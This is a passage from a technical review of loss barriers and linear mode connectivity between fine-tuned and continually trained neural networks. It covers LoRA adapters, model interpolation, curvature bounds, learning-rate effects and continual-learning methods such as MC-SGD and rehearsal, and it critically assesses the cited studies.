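where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B on the refusal benchmark, they give σ = 0.003 and p of at least 0.9. Taking p as 0.9, the guaranteed score drops to 50% at a distance of about 0.004 and to 2% at 0.01. The GRPO updates, which were short, had lengths between 1.00 and 1.84. At distances like these the guarantee is effectively zero, so the idea that ordinary fine-tuning stays safely inside the region rests on the experiments and not on the theorem.

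### Loss barriers between low-rank adapters

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the resources needed to fine-tune a large model. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains only pairs of much smaller matrices, whose products are added to some of the weight matrices. Each product normally starts at zero, so all LoRA runs on a checkpoint begin from the same model. This avoids an ambiguity in the adapter experiments of Qin and colleagues, where adapters with different random initializations had no common starting point.

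*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured the loss barrier between pairs of specialist models trained with LoRA. The barrier grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the paper's reference duration, when the specialists were heavily overfitted. The paper calls this barrier moderate and concludes that the models were still in the pretrained basin.

A barrier of 0.35 is not obviously negligible, however. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy per token, the typical probability of the correct token is about 30% lower than the endpoints' losses would suggest. The more useful result is probably that linear connectivity weakened gradually as training continued. The paper credits LoRA's low-rank constraint with keeping the barrier moderate, which is plausible, but testing this would require full fine-tuning for the same durations.

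*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) shows a clearer separation. It compared LoRA updates from several ways of training a model to reason, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given solutions; an offline version of GRPO; RIFT; and DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The loss was the cross-entropy of the correct final answer to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset.

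The loss rose steadily from 2.06 to 4.93 along the line from supervised fine-tuning to offline GRPO, then fell steadily to 2.25 along the line from offline GRPO to RIFT. The paper therefore places these three models in one basin. It reports a sharp barrier in the second half of the line from RIFT to DPO.

Both conclusions need some care. A steady rise or fall only means that no mixture is worse than both endpoints, a weaker condition than a zero loss barrier. A mixture halfway between offline GRPO and RIFT could have a loss of 4.90 and still meet this condition, even though the average of the two endpoint losses is 3.59.

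The barrier next to the DPO model depends on an unusual loss, which *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* bases on the probability of the answer immediately after the question, before any reasoning. A model that normally reasons at length may give the bare answer a low probability and still solve the problem. On a harder set of competition problems, the DPO model's correct solutions had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for the supervised model. The paper acknowledges the effect of length but maintains that the mixtures are broken even after allowing for it. Accuracy after full reasoning would be a more convincing measure.

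The DPO model also differed in its internal features. The supervised and RIFT models had a CKA, the similarity score used earlier for image classifiers, above 0.99 at every layer. For the offline GRPO and DPO models, CKA started near 0.93 and fell to about 0.45 from layer 25 onward.

### Mixing instruct and thinking models

Developers often release two versions of a language model, an "instruct" version that answers directly and a "thinking" version that reasons at length first. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, mixed such versions to control how much a model reasons. As a baseline, they tested three fixed mixtures for each of two pairs of models. One pair was the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, and the other was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The average accuracy below covers five mathematics benchmarks,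 including the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Share of thinking model | 4B pair, average accuracy | 4B pair, answers with explicit thinking | 7B pair, average accuracy | 7B pair, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% | 34.6% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% | 52.0% | 23.3% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% | 57.6% | 20.0% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% | 66.2% | 36.7% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% | 67.3% | 43.3% |

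Average accuracy shows no sign of a barrier. It is higher than the weighted average of the endpoints' accuracies at every mixing weight except 0.3 for the 4B pair, where it is only 0.3 percentage points lower. On AIME 2024, the equal mixture of the 7B pair scored 20.0%, well below the 31.7% halfway between its endpoints' scores. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap is three or four problems and may be due to chance.

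Behavior changed less evenly than accuracy. In the 4B pair, no responses included explicit thinking at 0.3, and all of them did at 0.7. Benchmark averages can hide a fairly abrupt switch from one way of answering to another.

In addition to these scores, Yang and colleagues cite the similarity of the weights as evidence of connectivity. They report that the weights of the instruct and thinking models have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, and take this to mean that the models are linearly connected. That doesn't follow, because both models inherited most of their weights' content from the same pretrained model, and their cosine similarity would be close to 1 after almost any modest fine-tuning. Two weight vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length, and Chen and colleagues found that a very small step in a bad direction is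 enough to ruin a model.

### How an experimental finding became a theorem

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues offer a proof that such models can be interpolated. Their "Theorem 1", which they attribute to Neyshabur and colleagues, states that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint stay in its basin, even with different tasks or training settings. It also states that they stay close in weight space and have similar features.

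Neyshabur and colleagues observed the pattern in a small number of image classifiers but did not prove that it must hold. Their observations can't establish a rule for every task and setting, let alone for language models after long reinforcement learning. Juneja and colleagues later found BERT classifiers that were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint but were not linearly connected.

The next step in the appendix has a separate flaw. A corollary states that any two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are linearly connected. The proof describes a basin as a connected region of low loss, then assumes the region is approximately convex, so that the straight line between the models stays inside it. Connectedness alone would not be enough, since curved low-loss paths join even networks trained from different random weights. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the convexity assumption,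 but an interpolation experiment is meant to test whether the region is convex between two fine-tuned models.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a Tencent survey (Song and Zheng, 2026), also changes the claim. It says, more cautiously, that models fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint "tend to" lie in the same basin, but it credits this to Frankle and colleagues. Their experiments used copies of a partly trained network on its original task, not models fine-tuned from a pretrained checkpoint.

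A shared start clearly matters in general. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) works with independently pretrained models and has to align their internal components before interpolating. *Task Vector Descent* (2026), a paper on continual fine-tuning, argues that large pretrained models are a promising setting for interpolation, but that arbitrary fine-tuned checkpoints are not guaranteed to merge safely. The evidence on shared checkpoints does not support a much stronger claim.

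Song and Zheng do give one bound that holds without assuming convexity. If C is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, then for two models A and B

L(average of A and B) − average of L(A) and L(B) ≤ (C/8) × (distance from A to B)²

The ES and GRPO models were about 173 apart after four tasks. The formula guarantees a rise of at most 0.1 at their midpoint only if C is below 0.00003, and C is presumably far larger, given the steep directions that Chen and colleagues found. If two models' updates were each as short as the GRPO update and at right angles to each other, the guarantee would still hold with C about 4,000 times larger. The formula doesn't include the checkpoint, which matters only because models that start from the same place and don't move far end up close together.

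## Why does a shared checkpoint keep fine-tuned models together, and when do they separate?

A shared starting point is not enough to keep fine-tuned models together, since two networks trained from identical random weights usually end up with a loss barrier between them. A pretrained checkpoint is already past early training, when tiny differences between runs have the largest effects. Fine-tuning also tends to move the weights only a short way, which limits how high a barrier can get. Two runs can still separate, and in fine-tuned image models the best-documented cause is a high learning rate.

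### The stability test

Frankle and colleagues devised a test for when the outcome of training becomes settled. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with its own random order of examples and random image alterations. They called the network stable at step k if the finished copies were linearly connected in test error. At k = 0, the copies share only their random starting weights.

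| Network | Training data | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 passes through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes through the data | 20% |

At k = 0, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. LeNet's small size alone does not explain its stability, because ResNet-20 is almost as small (274,000 weights against LeNet's 266,000). LeNet's task, classifying digits, is easier, but the two networks also differ in design and optimizer, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

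A copy made later has less training left and so less time to drift. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies for a full-length run at every value of k, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones. This version of the test resembles fine-tuning, which also starts from trained weights with a fresh schedule but usually changes the task.

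The test helps explain the control experiment by Neyshabur and colleagues, in which networks that started from identical random weights still ended up with barriers between them. Training from those weights could still lead to different basins, whereas the fine-tuned networks started from a checkpoint that had completed its ImageNet training. This explanation is incomplete because a new task has a new loss surface, so a network that is stable on ImageNet may not be stable on chest X-rays.

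### How small a difference is enough?

In the stability test, the copies see different data until the end of training, so a barrier could be the sum of many small differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this ongoing noise by training two copies on the same examples in the same order, with settings that make every calculation repeatable. They then changed the weights of one copy once, at a chosen step. Without this change, the two copies were identical at the end of training.

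For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights, changing the initial weights by 0.01% of their size was enough to cause a large barrier in training loss. Changing a single weight on that scale was also enough. This is well below the noise that hardware introduces when calculations are not strictly repeatable, so two runs from scratch with the same seed can presumably end in different basins. The same changes made after only 0.5% of training caused much lower barriers, and halfway through training it took a change of 10% to cause any barrier.

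Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower these barriers. A better matching method might have lowered them, but Kwok and colleagues think it more likely that the copies had learned different functions. The comparison with chaos in the paper's title is loose, because small differences grow exponentially in a simple chaotic system, and neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew that way.

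Pretrained networks were far less sensitive. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started from the final checkpoint, altering one copy by up to 1% at the start of fine-tuning left a barrier of 0.00 to two decimal places. When they swapped the two datasets, the barrier was at most 0.01.

The fine-tuned copies did drift apart, though. An alteration of 0.001% left them 39.4 apart at the end, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. Fine-tuning evidently amplifies small differences too, but here the copies spread out within a region that has no barriers. When fine-tuning started from a checkpoint taken after only 0.24% of pretraining, the barriers were more like those of training from scratch. So in this experiment, the shared checkpoint had to be well trained for the copies to have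 no barriers between them.

More pretraining sometimes raised the barriers between fine-tuned language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. Barriers were highest between models fine-tuned from the last checkpoint on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and on RTE, a small inference dataset. They saw a similar effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Among their image models, a vision transformer given an extra round of ImageNet training had barriers about ten times higher than its counterpart without it.

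This seems to conflict with Qin and colleagues' finding that the drop in test performance between fine-tuned RoBERTa models disappeared with longer pretraining. But their checkpoints came from much earlier in pretraining, and *The Butterfly Effect* mainly reports training loss rather than test performance. Stability may rise early in pretraining and fall much later, but the evidence for the fall is limited because each fine-tuning result in that paper averages two runs.

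The last BERT checkpoint may have overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle, as Kwok and colleagues suggest, but the accuracies they cite are not evidence for this. They point out that it was less accurate than the earlier checkpoints on these tasks. Those accuracies were measured before fine-tuning and are all close to chance (44% to 54% on QNLI, which has two possible answers). After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint gave the most accurate model on all five tasks they tried.

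### A limit on the height of a barrier

The distance between two models limits the barrier between them. Let d be the distance between models A and B, and let g(α) be the loss of the mixture αA + (1 − α)B. The curvature along the line between them is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes with distance. It is positive where the loss bends upward and negative where it bends downward, and a barrier requires negative curvature somewhere along the line.

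Suppose the curvature along the line never falls below −κ, where κ is zero or more. Going from α = 0 to α = 1 covers a distance of d, so the second derivative g″(α) is never below −κd². Now add just enough upward curvature to cancel the sharpest possible hump:

h(α) = g(α) + (κd²/2)α²

The second derivative of h is never negative, so h is convex and cannot rise above the straight line between its end values:

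g(α) + (κd²/2)α² ≤ αg(1) + (1 − α)g(0) + (κd²/2)α

Rearranging gives

g(α) − (αg(1) + (1 − α)g(0)) ≤ (κd²/2)α(1 − α)

The left side is the quantity whose maximum is the loss barrier. Since α(1 − α) is never more than 1/4,

Barrier(A, B) ≤ κd²/8

Song and Zheng's bound has the same form but uses the largest curvature in any direction. Only negative curvature along the line matters, so κ can be much smaller than their constant. The derivation assumes that the loss varies smoothly, so it does not apply to accuracy. The assumption is only approximately true for networks like ResNet-50, whose neurons switch on and off abruptly.

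On clipart, the networks that Neyshabur and colleagues trained from scratch ended 4.6 times as far apart as the fine-tuned ones (822 against 178). If κ were the same on both lines, the upper bound on the barrier would be about 21 times higher for the networks trained from scratch. For example, a barrier of 1.0 at a distance of 822 requires a κ of at least 0.000012. With exactly that κ, the barrier between the fine-tuned networks could be no higher than 0.047, which would be hard to see on a plot.

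### Why distance does not settle the matter

The same calculation does not explain the chest X-ray results. The distance between networks was similar in the two CheXpert pairs (255 and 200), so at equal κ the bounds differ by a factor of only 1.6, yet only the pair trained from scratch had a clear barrier. This does not contradict the bound, which limits the height of a barrier but does not imply that one exists. The pairs most likely differ in the shape of the loss along the line between their networks.

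Kwok and colleagues compared distances with barriers across many pairs of models. In small image networks the two were closely related, and the barrier rose steeply as the distance grew. In fine-tuned language models they found little or no relation, so we could not expect distances alone to reveal groups like those into which Juneja and colleagues separated BERT classifiers.

Pretraining could also make the loss surface flatter. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, measured the curvature of the loss at the end of training and found that the largest values were much smaller for fine-tuned image networks than for networks trained from scratch. In their two-dimensional plot of the final weights, networks fine-tuned on quite different datasets clustered around the pretrained weights, while a fine-tuned network and one trained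 from scratch were far apart even when trained on the same dataset.

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned networks stay in a flat region around the checkpoint. This agrees with the connectivity results, but they measured the upward curvature at a minimum, while the bound depends on the downward curvature between two minima. A flat minimum does not rule out a loss barrier some distance away.

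More direct evidence on curvature between models comes from Wortsman and colleagues, who compared weight averaging with an ensemble, which runs both models and averages their outputs. An ensemble does not need the models to share a basin. For mixtures of two models they derived the approximation

loss of the mixture − loss of the ensemble ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) × (−g″(α) + β²V)

Here β is a constant that adjusts how confident the predictions are, and V is large when the two models' outputs differ a lot across the labels that the mixture considers plausible. Where the loss curves downward along the line between the models, the first term in the brackets is positive, so mixing weights does worse than averaging outputs. The second term always favors averaging outputs, but it is small when the models are alike or the mixture is confident.

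In tests on CLIP models fine-tuned with different seeds, image alterations and learning rates, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the measured differences once the highest learning rate, 0.0001, was excluded.

### Learning rate and length of training

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between some of their fine-tuned CLIP models, mainly those trained with high learning rates. Models trained at a rate of 0.0001 ended far from the checkpoint, and the greedy recipe often rejected them.

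Comparing weight averaging with ensembling shows the same pattern. For pairs of models trained at low learning rates, averaging the weights and averaging the outputs gave similar accuracy, though neither did especially well. At moderate rates, both did well. At high rates, averaging the outputs was clearly better, as one would expect if a loss barrier between the models made the averaged weights less accurate. But high rates also produced less accurate models, and with either method, pairs trained at moderate rates did better than pairs trained at high rates.

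Even with these models included, the plain average of all 72 CLIP models reached 79.97% on ImageNet, compared with 80.38% for the best single model and 81.03% for the greedy average. On the out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet, the plain average was the best of the three. An average of many models can apparently stay accurate even when there is a barrier between two of them. One possible reason is that the parts of the updates that differ between runs largely cancel in a big average, which brings it back toward the checkpoint.

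A high learning rate seems to be most harmful early in training. Frankle and colleagues also studied pruned networks, which they made by training a network, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the others to their earlier values, and training again. These networks reached full accuracy only when they passed the stability test. A VGG-16 with 1.5% of its weights left, reset to their initial values, lost 2.8 percentage points of accuracy under the standard schedule. It lost only 0.2 points with a long warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually to the same maximum. *Model Merging* describes the condition as stability of the full network, but Frankle and colleagues tested the pruned network.

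Lengthening warm-up from 2% to 20% of training also increased the stability of the unpruned networks that Kwok and colleagues trained from scratch, as did using a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two changes still did not remove the barriers caused by alterations at the very start of training. The paper does not establish whether larger batches and weight decay increase stability, because its main text and appendix conflict on this.

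The effect of training length is less clear. The barrier between LoRA specialists trained on different material grew the longer they trained. But Frankle and colleagues, who trained copies of a network on the same data, found that extra training made no difference once the network was stable. Longer training may therefore separate models mainly when it keeps pulling them toward different solutions.

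### Leaving the basin on purpose

It would sometimes be useful for fine-tuned models to separate, because an ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes, and models from one basin tend to be rather alike. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned from one ImageNet-pretrained checkpoint with ensembles of five fine-tuned from separately pretrained checkpoints. On SUN-397, a dataset of scenes, the single-checkpoint ensemble scored 62.2% and the other 64.7%. The ensembles from separate checkpoints also did better on the other two target datasets and with both kinds of pretraining they tried, though on CIFAR-10 the gap was only 0.17 percentage points.

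Pretraining several checkpoints is expensive, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried to get equally varied models from one. They fine-tuned a model, then repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, saving a model at the end of each cycle. With low rates and short cycles, the models stayed in the basin and were so similar that combining them helped little. With high rates and long cycles, accuracy dropped along the line between the first and fifth models' weights, which showed that the procedure had left the basin.

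Test accuracy fell from one model to the next, most steeply in the runs that left the basin, while training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum. Adding more of these models to the ensembles made them worse. The best results came from intermediate settings, where the models explored the basin without leaving it.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues interpret this as the models overfitting the target data and losing the benefits of pretraining. But test accuracy also fell, though by less, in runs that stayed in the basin. The runs that left the basin also had more training at higher learning rates, so the experiment does not show which of the two lowered accuracy. The researchers leave open whether a better method could find good models outside the basin.

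A variant of the method shows that the separation builds up over several cycles. This variant starts every cycle from the first fine-tuned model instead of the previous one. With the same high learning rates and long cycles, the resulting models stayed much closer to being connected, and accuracy no longer fell steadily from one to the next. With its own best settings, the variant scored 64.2% on SUN-397, closing most of the gap to the ensemble from separate checkpoints. It also worked better than the sequential version for fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet.

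### Do different optimizers lead to different basins?

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, with Muon, a newer one. When used with weight decay, which constantly pulls weights toward zero, AdamW limits the size of each individual weight, while Muon limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input.

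Zhang and colleagues proved that in a wide enough two-layer network, the zero-loss solutions allowed by one optimizer's limit form a connected set. They also constructed a small network in which the AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate pieces, so any path between them, straight or curved, must cross a barrier. The optimizer can therefore determine where training ends, at least in this constructed case.

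In their experiments on a real language model, they pretrained GPT-2 rather than fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint. There was a substantial loss barrier on the straight line even between two models trained with the same optimizer, so a difference in optimizers can't explain it. They did find other low-loss paths, including between models trained with AdamW and Muon.

For fine-tuned models, indirect evidence points the other way. Wortsman and colleagues varied the optimizer, the learning rate and the image augmentation one at a time, and averaged the models from the two extremes of each range. In most cases the average beat the best single model in the range. Hoy and colleagues' evolution-strategies and reinforcement-learning models also mixed well, as measured by accuracy, despite a hundredfold difference in the size of their updates. Neither experiment measured loss barriers between fine-tuned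 models that differed only in whether they were trained with AdamW or Muon.

### Moving an update to another checkpoint

If the starting point determines the basin, applying the same fine-tuning update to another checkpoint should lead to that checkpoint's basin. In *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, Chijiwa (2023) tested this by fine-tuning one ImageNet checkpoint on a new dataset, such as photographs of cars or birds, and applying the resulting change in weights to a second, separately pretrained checkpoint.

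Adding the change directly to the second checkpoint always failed, because the two networks' neurons were not in corresponding positions. Chijiwa's method therefore applies the change in up to 40 steps. At each step, it computes both networks' gradients on the target data, finds the reordering of neurons that makes the gradients agree best, and applies the reordered change to the second network. Accuracy first climbed well above what direct addition achieved, then dropped. Chijiwa fine-tuned from the most accurate point, which was faster than fine-tuning from the second checkpoint.

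The transplanted model landed in nearly the same basin as a model fine-tuned from the second checkpoint in the usual way. For comparison, Chijiwa also reordered the neurons of the original fine-tuned model to match, without moving it to the second checkpoint. Mild accuracy barriers still separated this model from the one fine-tuned from the second checkpoint. Imperfect matching could explain some of that, but it would have affected the transplanted model too.

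This is good evidence that the basin depends on where fine-tuning starts and not on the particular update. But the evidence is less independent than it looks, because the transplanted model received further fine-tuning from a point near the second checkpoint. Such runs generally stay together, so most of the result was already expected.

Chijiwa also used two checkpoints, one pretrained on a tenth of ImageNet, with about 50% validation accuracy, and one pretrained on all of it, with about 72%. A model fine-tuned from the weaker checkpoint generalized poorly to new images from the target dataset. After Chijiwa transferred the update from that fine-tuning to the stronger checkpoint and fine-tuned further, the model generalized better, as models fine-tuned from the stronger checkpoint did.

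## Are models trained on tasks in sequence connected to models trained on them jointly?

Most of the fine-tuned models compared so far learned a single task. A network that learns several tasks one after another usually suffers from catastrophic forgetting. Its accuracy on the first task collapses while it trains on the second, because the second task's loss doesn't penalize changes to the weights that the first task depends on. Training on all the tasks at once mostly avoids this problem. The sequential solution is the set of weights a network reaches by training on the tasks one after another, and the multitask solution is the set it reaches by training on them together.

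In small image networks, straight low-loss lines connect the multitask solution to both the sequential solution and the first task's solution when joint training starts from the first task's solution. Along each line, the loss stays low only for a particular task. The evidence for language models is less direct.

### Two ways to continue from the first task

In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) trained a network on task 1, then continued training from those weights in two separate runs, one on task 2 data only and the other on data from both tasks. Joint training usually starts from random weights, but starting both runs from the same weights removes one reason for their results to differ.

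They did this with two sequences of five tasks. In Rotated MNIST, each task shows handwritten digits turned a further 22.5 degrees. In Split CIFAR-100, each task consists of five of the dataset's 100 classes. The joint run added one task at a time to its loss, so that it kept pace with the sequential run. For the first two tasks, the validation loss behaved as follows:

| Line between | Loss measured on | Along the line |
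|---|---|---|
| Task-1 solution and multitask solution | Task 1 | Stays low |
| Sequential solution and multitask solution | Task 2 | Stays low |
| Task-1 solution and sequential solution | Task 1 | Rises |

The task-1 loss also stayed low on the lines to the later multitask solutions and rose on the lines to the later sequential ones.

Mirzadeh and colleagues describe the task-1 and sequential solutions as not connected, but they use the word differently from the loss-barrier definition. They call two models connected if the loss is low everywhere on the line between them, including at both ends. The sequential solution has forgotten task 1, so its task-1 loss is high and the two solutions don't meet this definition, even if there is no loss barrier. The third row of the table therefore shows only that the sequential solution forgot task 1. The first two rows are more informative, because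 the loss could be high between two good solutions.

On Split CIFAR-100, the connection depended on the shared starting point. When the joint run started from different random weights, a loss barrier separated its solution from the task-1 solution. On the MNIST tasks, the loss stayed low along the line between the two solutions even with different starting weights. This fits the stability test, where a small MNIST network was stable from the first step.

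### A worked example

Two weights are enough to reproduce the pattern. Call them x and y, and let the losses of the two tasks be

L₁ = (10x² + 0.1y²)/2

L₂ = 5(x + y − 2)²

Task 1's loss is lowest at (0, 0) and rises steeply with x but very gently with y. Every point on the line x + y = 2 solves Task 2 perfectly.

Start at (0, 0) and descend on L₂ alone. The slope of L₂ is always the same in x as in y, so the two weights grow together until they reach (1, 1). Descending on L₁ + L₂ instead leads to the point where both derivatives of the sum are zero:

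10x + 10(x + y − 2) = 0

0.1y + 10(x + y − 2) = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives y = 100x. Substituting this into the first equation gives x = 20/1020, or about 0.02, so y is about 1.96.

| Solution | Weights | Distance from the task-1 solution | L₁ | L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Sequential | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Multitask | (0.02, 1.96) | 1.96 | 0.19 | 0.002 |

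The point that forgets is the nearer one. Joint training goes farther but travels almost entirely in the direction that task 1 hardly notices.

All three lines show the same pattern as in the experiment. L₁ never exceeds 0.19 between the task-1 and multitask solutions, and L₂ never exceeds 0.002 between the sequential and multitask solutions. From the task-1 solution to the sequential one, L₁ equals 5.05α², where α is the fraction of the distance covered. This curve lies below the straight line 5.05α everywhere between the endpoints, so the loss barrier is zero even though the sequential model has forgotten task 1.

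Distances in the real networks agreed with the example. After five tasks, the sequential solution was closer to the task-1 solution than the multitask solution was, but it performed far worse on task 1. CKA scores, which compare internal features, were roughly the same for both kinds of solution, so they did not explain the difference either. The paper is inconsistent about which kind was slightly more similar to the task-1 solution.

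### Does curvature explain it?

At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero, so for a small enough move the rise in loss depends on the curvature. Let Δ be the change in the weights since task 1, and let H be the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the task-1 loss at its minimum. Then

rise in task-1 loss ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½λ‖Δ‖²

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. The middle expression is half the curvature in the direction of travel times the squared distance. In the worked example, the curvature of L₁ is 5.05 toward the sequential solution and about 0.10 toward the multitask solution. Multiplying each curvature by half the squared distance to that solution gives the losses of 5.05 and 0.19.

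Mirzadeh and colleagues propose that joint training does the same thing in real networks. Its loss still includes the task-1 data, so it moves the weights in directions where the task-1 loss curves little. When a model trains on task 2 alone, nothing in the loss keeps the weights from moving in directions where the task-1 loss curves sharply.

An experiment on Rotated MNIST estimated the 50 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian at the task-1 solution, along with their eigenvectors, the directions in which the loss has those curvatures. After five epochs per task, the direction from the task-1 solution to the sequential solution overlapped with the eigenvectors with the highest curvature, while the direction to the multitask solution had a cosine near zero with all of them.

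The near-zero cosines are weak evidence by themselves, because a random direction in a network with about 90,000 weights would also have near-zero cosines. The sequential direction's overlap with the steep eigenvectors did need an explanation, but it appeared after five passes of training and not after 20. After 20 passes, neither direction overlapped with those eigenvectors, yet the sequential solution still forgot task 1.

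Low curvature at the start of the line therefore doesn't guarantee that the loss stays low along it. A loss of 0.05t² + 5t⁴, where t is the distance travelled, has a curvature of only 0.1 at t = 0, as low as in the y direction in the example, but it reaches 5.05 at t = 1. The revised explanation is that the multitask solutions stay within the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate, while the sequential solution leaves it. This fits the flat lines, but the Hessian test covered only the starting point and did not measure where the approximation breaks down.

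### Tasks with little in common

Low-loss lines to a multitask solution require a good solution for both tasks near the first task's solution. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues made this condition harder to meet by training on MNIST and then on a corrupted version of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. As they added more random noise to the Fashion-MNIST images, or gave random labels to a larger share of them, the multitask solution gradually separated from the sequential one on the task-2 loss.

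They conclude that without shared structure between tasks, no multitask solution is linearly connected to the first task's solution. The two experiments do not quite show this, because they measured task-2 loss along the line to the sequential solution. Noise and random labels also make a task harder and encourage memorization, so they changed more than the amount of structure the tasks shared. A third experiment removed some task-1 classes from the joint training data and found that task-1 loss rose along the line from the task-1 solution. This rise was nearly guaranteed, because the joint run no longer had any reason to preserve those classes.

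Results on Permuted MNIST, another of the paper's benchmarks, make the strong form of the conclusion harder to accept. Each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, so the tasks share no visual structure, only the ten labels. A training method based on linear connectivity still worked well on 20 of these tasks, and the paper extends the test to 50.

### Using the lines to train

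That method is mode connectivity SGD, or MC-SGD. It looks for weights joined by low-loss lines both to the solution for all earlier tasks and to the solution for the new one. Let P be the weights before the new task. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Train from P on the new task in the ordinary way, which gives weights Q that may have forgotten the earlier tasks.
2. Find the weights w that minimize the loss below, summed over a few evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1.
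3. Store some examples of the new task, and use w as P for the next one.

Σ [ L_old(P + α(w − P)) + L_new(Q + α(w − Q)) ]

The first term is the loss on earlier tasks along the line from P to w, and the second is the loss on the new task along the line from Q to w. Five points per line were enough. The earlier data are no longer available, so the method estimates the loss on earlier tasks from a small memory holding one example per class per task.

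In the worked example, minimizing the averages over the lines leads to the same point as ordinary joint training, because the average of L₁ over the line from (0, 0) to w is exactly a third of L₁ at w, and the same is true of L₂ over the line from (1, 1). The line terms can change the result only where the loss is not quadratic or where a few stored examples misrepresent the old tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues had the second case in mind, and hoped that restricting the search in this way would make up for storing few examples.

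The main comparison used 20 tasks. The networks were trained for one epoch on each task, except for the first CIFAR-100 task, which had five epochs. The table gives the average accuracy over all 20 tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 44.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 70.7% | 48.5% | 42.7% |
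| Experience replay | 72.4% | 69.2% | 46.9% |
| Stable SGD | 80.1% | 70.8% | 59.9% |
| MC-SGD | 85.3% | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| Joint training | 89.5% | 89.8% | 68.8% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and experience replay mixes stored examples into the new training data. Stable SGD, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, stores nothing and adjusts the learning rate and its decay, the batch size and dropout so that training ends in flatter regions of the loss.

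MC-SGD closes most of the gap to joint training, but on Split CIFAR-100 the lines account for only a small part of the improvement. The method uses the settings of Stable SGD to find Q. Stable SGD alone was 19.5 percentage points better than plain training, and MC-SGD added another 3.4. On Rotated MNIST, MC-SGD added 11.5 points, so the lines or the stored examples contributed much more there. As intended, the loss on task 1 was nearly flat between the task-1 solution and the MC-SGD solutions, even after 20 tasks.

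### Where does training with stored examples end up?

Experience replay, also called rehearsal, approximates joint training with a small sample of the old data. In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) asked whether networks trained this way also end up near the multitask solution. They trained networks on sequences of five tasks taken from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each batch held ten new examples and ten from a memory that stored 50 or 100 examples per task.

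The training path, plotted on a plane, first heads toward the solution that plain training on task 2 would reach, then bends and follows the edge of the region where the loss on the stored task-1 examples is low. The worked example has a similar bend. With very small steps, joint descent from (0, 0) first heads toward (1, 1), because L₁ has no slope at the start. It reaches x = 0.55, where L₁ is about 1.5, before turning back toward the gentle valley.

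Verwimp and colleagues conclude that rehearsal stays in the low-loss region of the first task. They found that the task-1 loss rose steadily, without a bump, on the line from the first solution to the rehearsal solution. This evidence is not conclusive, because plain sequential training that forgets everything can also produce a steady rise, as it does in the worked example. In a more convincing test, they trained pairs of networks from the same task-1 solution with different stored examples, and the loss did not rise on the line between the two resulting networks, after two tasks or after five. They repeated the Mini-ImageNet experiments 100 times and saw no exceptions.

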